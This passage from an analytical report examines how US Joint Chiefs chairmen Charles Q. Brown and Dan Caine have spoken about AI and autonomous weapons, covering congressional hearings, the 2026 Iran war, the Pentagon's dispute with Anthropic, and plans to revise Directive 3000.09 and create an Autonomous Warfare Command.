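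On 28 August 2024, Brown told South American defense leaders in Santiago, Chile, that it was not enough "to just sprinkle 'AI dust' on everything and expect transformation." Olay (2024) reported in *Brown, Southcom Commander Call for Harnessing AI, Developing Space Domain* that he named seven challenges: infrastructure, architecture, data, focus, resourcing, talent and culture. The list includes neither better algorithms nor human control of weapons. Brown evidently thought the technology was ahead of the organizations trying to use it.

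That September, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With General CQ Brown, Jr*, he made further claims about future forces, which were more modest than Milley's and easier to check. Asked what the military would look like in five or ten years, he said he could not predict it but could say what he hoped for. He expected more one-way attack drones, like those in Ukraine and the Middle East, and more uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted ones and carry weapons, jammers or sensors. He wanted some equipment to be cheap enough to lose or to abandon when the threat changed. He also said the military had no real career field for data science and would need one if it was serious about AI.

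Brown sounded much like Milley on China. He did not see a war as "imminent or inevitable", and he was fairly confident that the United States could deter an attack on Taiwan. He said the country would have to deal with China over the long term, whatever happened there. He did not present AI as decisive in the contest.

### Dismissal and later remarks

Trump dismissed Brown on 21 February 2025. The press had named Brown as a likely target since the election, and he was visiting the border when the news came. He told his staff by video to stay focused on defending the country. The dismissal had no apparent connection with his views on AI.

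He discussed human judgment in more detail that autumn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With General Charles Q. Brown, Jr*. When he started flying F-16s they had no GPS, so he navigated with a map, a heading and a watch, looking out of the window for the right bridge. He said people who have always had GPS can't give directions to their own house. He argued that operators need the basic skills to tell whether the technology is doing what they want. He said the same of autonomy and of AI, which he said gives good answers only to people who ask good questions.

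Brown's idea of human control differed from Milley's. A human in the loop who approves every strike but can't tell when the software is wrong adds little protection. Brown's remedy was competence, which is harder to write into a rule than human approval. Competence would not be enough by itself, since even a very skilled operator can do nothing about a weapon that has flown out of contact.

Brown worried that adversaries with different values might use AI in ways that the United States would not, and that Washington would be slow to respond. Froman asked whether this would lead to a race to the bottom. Brown said no, because the United States could respond in other ways that suited its strengths and values. He gave no example, and it isn't obvious how the United States could respond if an enemy gained several seconds in every engagement by leaving people out of decisions.

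He was still more concerned about going too slowly. In his 15 years as a general, he said, Congress had passed only one defense budget on time, and without a budget the Pentagon cannot start new programs. He spoke of "delusions of killer robots", then conceded that such a thing "could maybe happen". He said people should think ahead and put safeguards in place, but did not say what the safeguards should be.

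## Dan Caine, from 2025: autonomous weapons in wartime

Brown mostly discussed autonomous weapons as something the armed forces would have to prepare for. Dan Caine, who became chairman in April 2025, has had to discuss them during a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and members of Congress soon asked whether AI was choosing targets. Caine has welcomed autonomous weapons more openly than Brown did and has told US troops to expect attacks by them, but he has said little in public about how much control people should keep over such weapons.

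### "Frankly a poor buyer"

Caine had been an F-16 pilot, a special operations officer, and an entrepreneur and investor. He drew on his business experience in answering the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose record of his confirmation hearing on 1 April 2025 was published as *To Consider the Nomination of Lieutenant General John D. Caine* (2026). When the committee asked in writing why promising research so often failed to reach the troops, he blamed changing priorities and unreliable funding, and called the Pentagon "frankly a poor buyer". He said that as a defense entrepreneur he had met problems at every stage, from bidding for contracts to delivering the goods. He also worried that the department's innovation offices were colliding with each other.

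The committee gave him a list of 14 critical technologies, which included AI and autonomy, and asked what else the Pentagon should invest in. He chose advanced manufacturing because it would help the country produce complex systems faster and more cheaply.

Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, asked Caine whether the Pentagon should tear down its system for setting requirements and rebuild it. Caine wanted the system to be faster but said the solution was "probably somewhere in the middle". The Pentagon went further four months later and abolished the system.

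Caine also wanted quicker testing, especially of commercial technology, though he wrote that effective testing had to remain fundamental. He said the test ranges could not reproduce modern electronic warfare. In major exercises, people had to estimate subjectively what jamming would do to each side. This is a particular problem for autonomous weapons, because a main reason to build them is that they can keep working when an enemy jams their communications. Without realistic jamming, the tests that Directive 3000.09 requires reveal little about what a weapon will do after it loses contact. Caine's answers on testing cover whether a weapon works but not who should decide to fire it.

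Caine appealed to industry at the AI+ Expo in Washington in June 2025, telling the audience that "the joint force needs your help", according to DOD News' *Caine Calls on Industry*. That September he said his team was already using AI to "see and sense" where tensions in the world might escalate. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that he also claimed to be using some emerging artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, so he was probably using it loosely.

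### AI in the war with Iran

The war began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by 8 April, according to Pentagon figures that Senator Mark Kelly quoted at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 30 April (transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request*, 2026). Pentagon leaders said the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google had left, had aided the campaign (Harper, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, 2026).

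A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which helps explain why lawmakers wanted to know how closely anyone had checked them. The pace does not show that software chose the targets. Planners had probably picked many of them before the war, and a large staff can check many at once.

A strike that hit a girls' school in the opening hours of the war made their questions more urgent. Two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Kirsten Gillibrand, said the strike had killed hundreds. Lawmakers asked the Pentagon whether AI had played a part. At the 30 April hearing, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that a general from outside the chain of command was still investigating, and he would not estimate when a report might appear. He rejected the suggestion that AI was "running targeting".

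Even if he was right, AI could have contributed to the strike. For example, software might have put the building on a list of suggested targets, and a person might have approved it without noticing the mistake. The cause could also have been something unrelated to AI, such as an outdated map or a missile that went off course. Caine offered no explanation at the hearing. When Senator Dan Sullivan asked whether US forces ever targeted civilians, Caine replied, "Sir, never intentionally."

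### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and would not lift its restrictions on using them for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Shortly before the war, Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out its products. Anthropic went to court, and in late March a federal judge temporarily blocked both the designation and the order. As of late April the government intended to appeal, according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026).

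By then the government was treating Anthropic as both a danger and a valued supplier. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had access to Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic had held back from public release. President Trump said the company was "shaping up" and could be of great use. Senator Jacky Rosen told Hegseth that the administration could not credibly take both positions.

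Hegseth compared Anthropic's terms to Boeing selling the military airplanes and then "telling us who we can shoot at". The comparison is not very close, because the restriction on weapons was about whether software could act without a person, not which enemies the military could attack. His objection that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may do was stronger, since US policy permits autonomous weapons. But he also said that keeping a human in the loop was "part of our terms of service anyway". If so, he and Anthropic disagreed less about the rule on weapons than about who had the authority to set it.

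Caine has no known part in the dispute. He has often urged the Pentagon and its suppliers to share risk, most recently in September 2026, according to *Gen. Caine urges industry to lean more into ‘shared risk’* (Vincent, 2026). He seems to have meant mainly the financial risk of developing new products. But a supplier that shares the risk of an autonomous weapon going wrong may well want some say in how the military uses it.

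### "Everything we do"

Caine made his best-known remark on the subject at Vanderbilt University on 23 April 2026. Asked how autonomous weapons would fit into the future of warfare, he said they would be a "key and essential part of everything we do". He said the joint force was thinking a lot about how to apply the technology to drones and to command and control. He also said that probably everyone in the audience used a large language model every day, which was not true of people at the Pentagon, and that the military needed to become "early adopters".

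Caine's claim about "everything" is broad and hard to test. Milley had given a fraction and a range of years for his robotic forces, but Caine gave neither. He also grouped together uses of AI that carry very different risks. A language model that drafts a staff paper, a program that helps a commander track units and a drone that picks its own target could all count as adopting AI, but only the drone raises the question of who decides to kill. In Defense One's account, Caine set no limit on what a weapon might do by itself.

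### Hegseth's answers and Caine's silence

A week later Caine sat beside Hegseth at the Senate hearing. Gillibrand complained that she had not yet heard the witnesses rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions, even where nuclear weapons were involved. Hegseth responded while answering the next senator, but did not mention nuclear weapons. "There is a human in the loop on decisions that are made," he said, and he called the suggestion that there might not be "a classic Anthropic talking point".

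Rosen later asked Hegseth to confirm that a human would always be in the loop when the military used AI for lethal targeting. He answered, "We follow the law, and humans make decisions." Wicker tried to help by saying that this meant yes. Hegseth replied, "The answer is we follow the law, absolutely." When Rosen said that this was not enough, he told her, "AI is not making lethal decisions."

Rosen had asked about the future, but Hegseth described current practice. His promise to follow the law did not answer the question either. Directive 3000.09, which Rosen had quoted to him, does not require a human in the loop, and the Pentagon can change it because it is department policy, not a statute.

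According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, no senator asked Caine whether a person must approve a strike, and he did not address the issue.

This reveals little about what he thinks, because he avoided several other sensitive subjects that day. He left it to political leaders to identify Iran's "center of gravity", the source of power on which everything else depends. He also would not say whether Ukraine had been "militarily defeated", a claim a senator attributed to Trump. He told the committee that his model was George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, whom he admired for being candid with civilian leaders and committed to their control of the military.

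If the senators had asked Caine whether policy should require a human in the loop, he would probably have deferred to Hegseth. But a chairman could answer the military part of the question, such as how often targeting software makes mistakes or how long an officer typically spends checking its suggestions, without taking a position on policy. At his confirmation hearing, Caine had agreed to give the committee his personal views when asked, even if they differed from the administration's.

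### Hunted formations

Caine gave his fullest account of autonomous warfare on 16 September 2026, at the Air, Space and Cyber Conference. Like Milley, he said that AI and autonomous systems were changing the character of war (Stassis, 2026, *US military must adapt as formations will be ‘hunted’ by autonomous systems*). His main example was the first-person-view drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot in Ukraine steers by watching video from its camera.

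The pilot needs a working link to the drone, so the obvious defense is to jam that link. Caine said that some of these drones now use computer vision to keep flying toward their targets after they lose GPS or the link to the pilot. Jamming doesn't stop these drones, so defenders have to hide, put up a physical barrier or shoot them down. Because the drones are cheap, even a small unit can afford precise weapons. A week earlier, Caine had said that the price of lethality was "on an exponential decrease", though the published quotation included no figures.

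He concluded from this that US forces must assume their formations "will be hunted by autonomous systems", jammed, and tracked in real time. He wanted the forces to have a "high-low mix" of expensive and cheap weapons, and he asked what would become of close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops.

His example does not fully support the word "hunted". If a pilot has chosen a particular vehicle and the software only steers the drone through the last stretch, a person has still selected the target. Under Directive 3000.09 such a weapon would probably count as semi-autonomous. A drone that hunts would have to search an area and choose a target itself. Much of the same technology could serve both purposes, so it is reasonable for Caine to tell troops to prepare for drones that hunt, but the drone he described in Ukraine sounds more like one steered to a target a pilot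 had chosen. In either case, once the link is gone nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

Caine said that in certain places on the front, the life expectancy of a newly arrived Russian recruit was "as little as 20 to 30 minutes". He gave no source in Harper's account, and the figure cannot be true of much of the front. If recruits survived for 30 minutes on average, Russia would need 480 of them a day to keep ten men at a single position. Wicker had put total Russian casualties at 1.2 million in a war then in its fifth year. That is roughly 800 a day along the whole front, and casualties normally include the wounded. Caine's number might be true of men crossing open ground in the worst places. He did not say how many recruits were killed by drones with computer vision rather than by drones controlled by a pilot, artillery or mines.

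His other example was a rescue. After an Army Apache helicopter went down in the Strait of Hormuz near Oman in June, a US naval unit called Task Force 59 sent a Corsair, an autonomous boat made by Saronic, to find and recover the two crew members. Caine said that AI had turned a mass of data into a clear picture of the area, but he gave most of the credit to the sailors who ran the network and had spent years testing it. The rescue is good evidence that uncrewed vessels can be useful in a war zone, but it isn't evidence about autonomous weapons, because a rescue doesn't require a decision to use force.

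Caine said in a speech that the advantage in a future war would go to the side that can see, understand, decide and act first. In the published accounts of the speech, he did not say what US weapons should do after they lose their communications links, or how to reconcile acting that fast with human approval, a question Dunford and Milley had also left open.

In late October, Caine urged military logistics leaders to be "creative and entrepreneurial", according to *Gen. Caine urges defense logistics leaders to be ‘creative and entrepreneurial’* (2026).

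### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, five weeks after Hegseth told Rosen that the department followed the law, Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, about two weeks before Caine's speech. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. The Pentagon has to notify Congress of a revision, so Congress could learn of one before the public does.

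Caine has no known personal role in the revision, though his staff may well have contributed. Nothing he has said in public shows whether he wanted looser rules, stricter ones or no change.

A Senate panel also approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, Liang reported in June. Rules in a statute would be harder to undo than the directive, because neither Hegseth nor a later secretary could rewrite them without Congress. To become law, they would still have to pass both chambers in the same form, and Trump would have to sign them or Congress would have to override his veto. It is also unclear what happened to the Senate rules, and Caine is not known to have taken a side.

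### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth told the senators in April that the budget request included $54 billion for drones and defenses against them, and that he was considering a "sub-unified command", a headquarters under an existing combatant command. On 30 September he announced a bigger organization, an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have a four-star officer in charge and some of the powers of an armed service. It is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programs together and get cheap uncrewed systems to the forces quickly.

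Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, are setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command and report directly to Hegseth. Vincent (2026) obtained their memo of 30 November for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. In it, they aim for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo set deadlines of 4 December for the Pentagon to direct the services on career fields for robotics and 7 January for it to send Trump a nominee for commander. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

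The command's mission statement includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment with weapons that cost less than their targets. This fits with Caine's remarks on the falling price of lethality, but there is no public evidence that the idea for the command came from him. Hegseth told the project's staff to work with the Joint Staff, which Caine directs, but Vincent does not mention Caine. The memo's published passages cover organization, purchasing and people, but not how much autonomy the weapons should have.

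### China

Caine regards China as a serious threat, but it is less prominent in his public remarks on AI than it was in Dunford's or Milley's. In written answers in 2025, he called the Indo-Pacific the priority theater and discussed China's nuclear arsenal at length, which the Pentagon expected to grow from about 600 warheads in 2024 to more than 1,000 by 2030. At the AI+ Expo he listed China's military growth alongside the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, North Korea's nuclear program and terrorism. In his September 2026 speech he drew his main examples from Ukraine and the Persian Gulf. His emphasis may reflect the wars he had to deal with more than a belief that China matters less.

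In April 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked Caine about Chinese military AI. Caine said the PLA was trying to use AI in command and control, intelligence, weapons and, to some extent, supply. He said the United States was doing the same, and "in many cases, we are out in front of them". He called the American lead in computing power critical and said losing it could put US forces at risk. Banks seemed to be leading up to limits on chip sales to China, but Caine said only that there was always a balance between commerce and protection, and that this was a matter of policy. Dunford had been much more willing to criticize American companies for their business in China.

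Caine also told the senators that his Chinese counterpart was probably watching US operations closely and was "envious" of what the joint force could do. But Senator Tammy Duckworth said that as many as a third of the US assets in the Middle East were originally meant for the Indo-Pacific.
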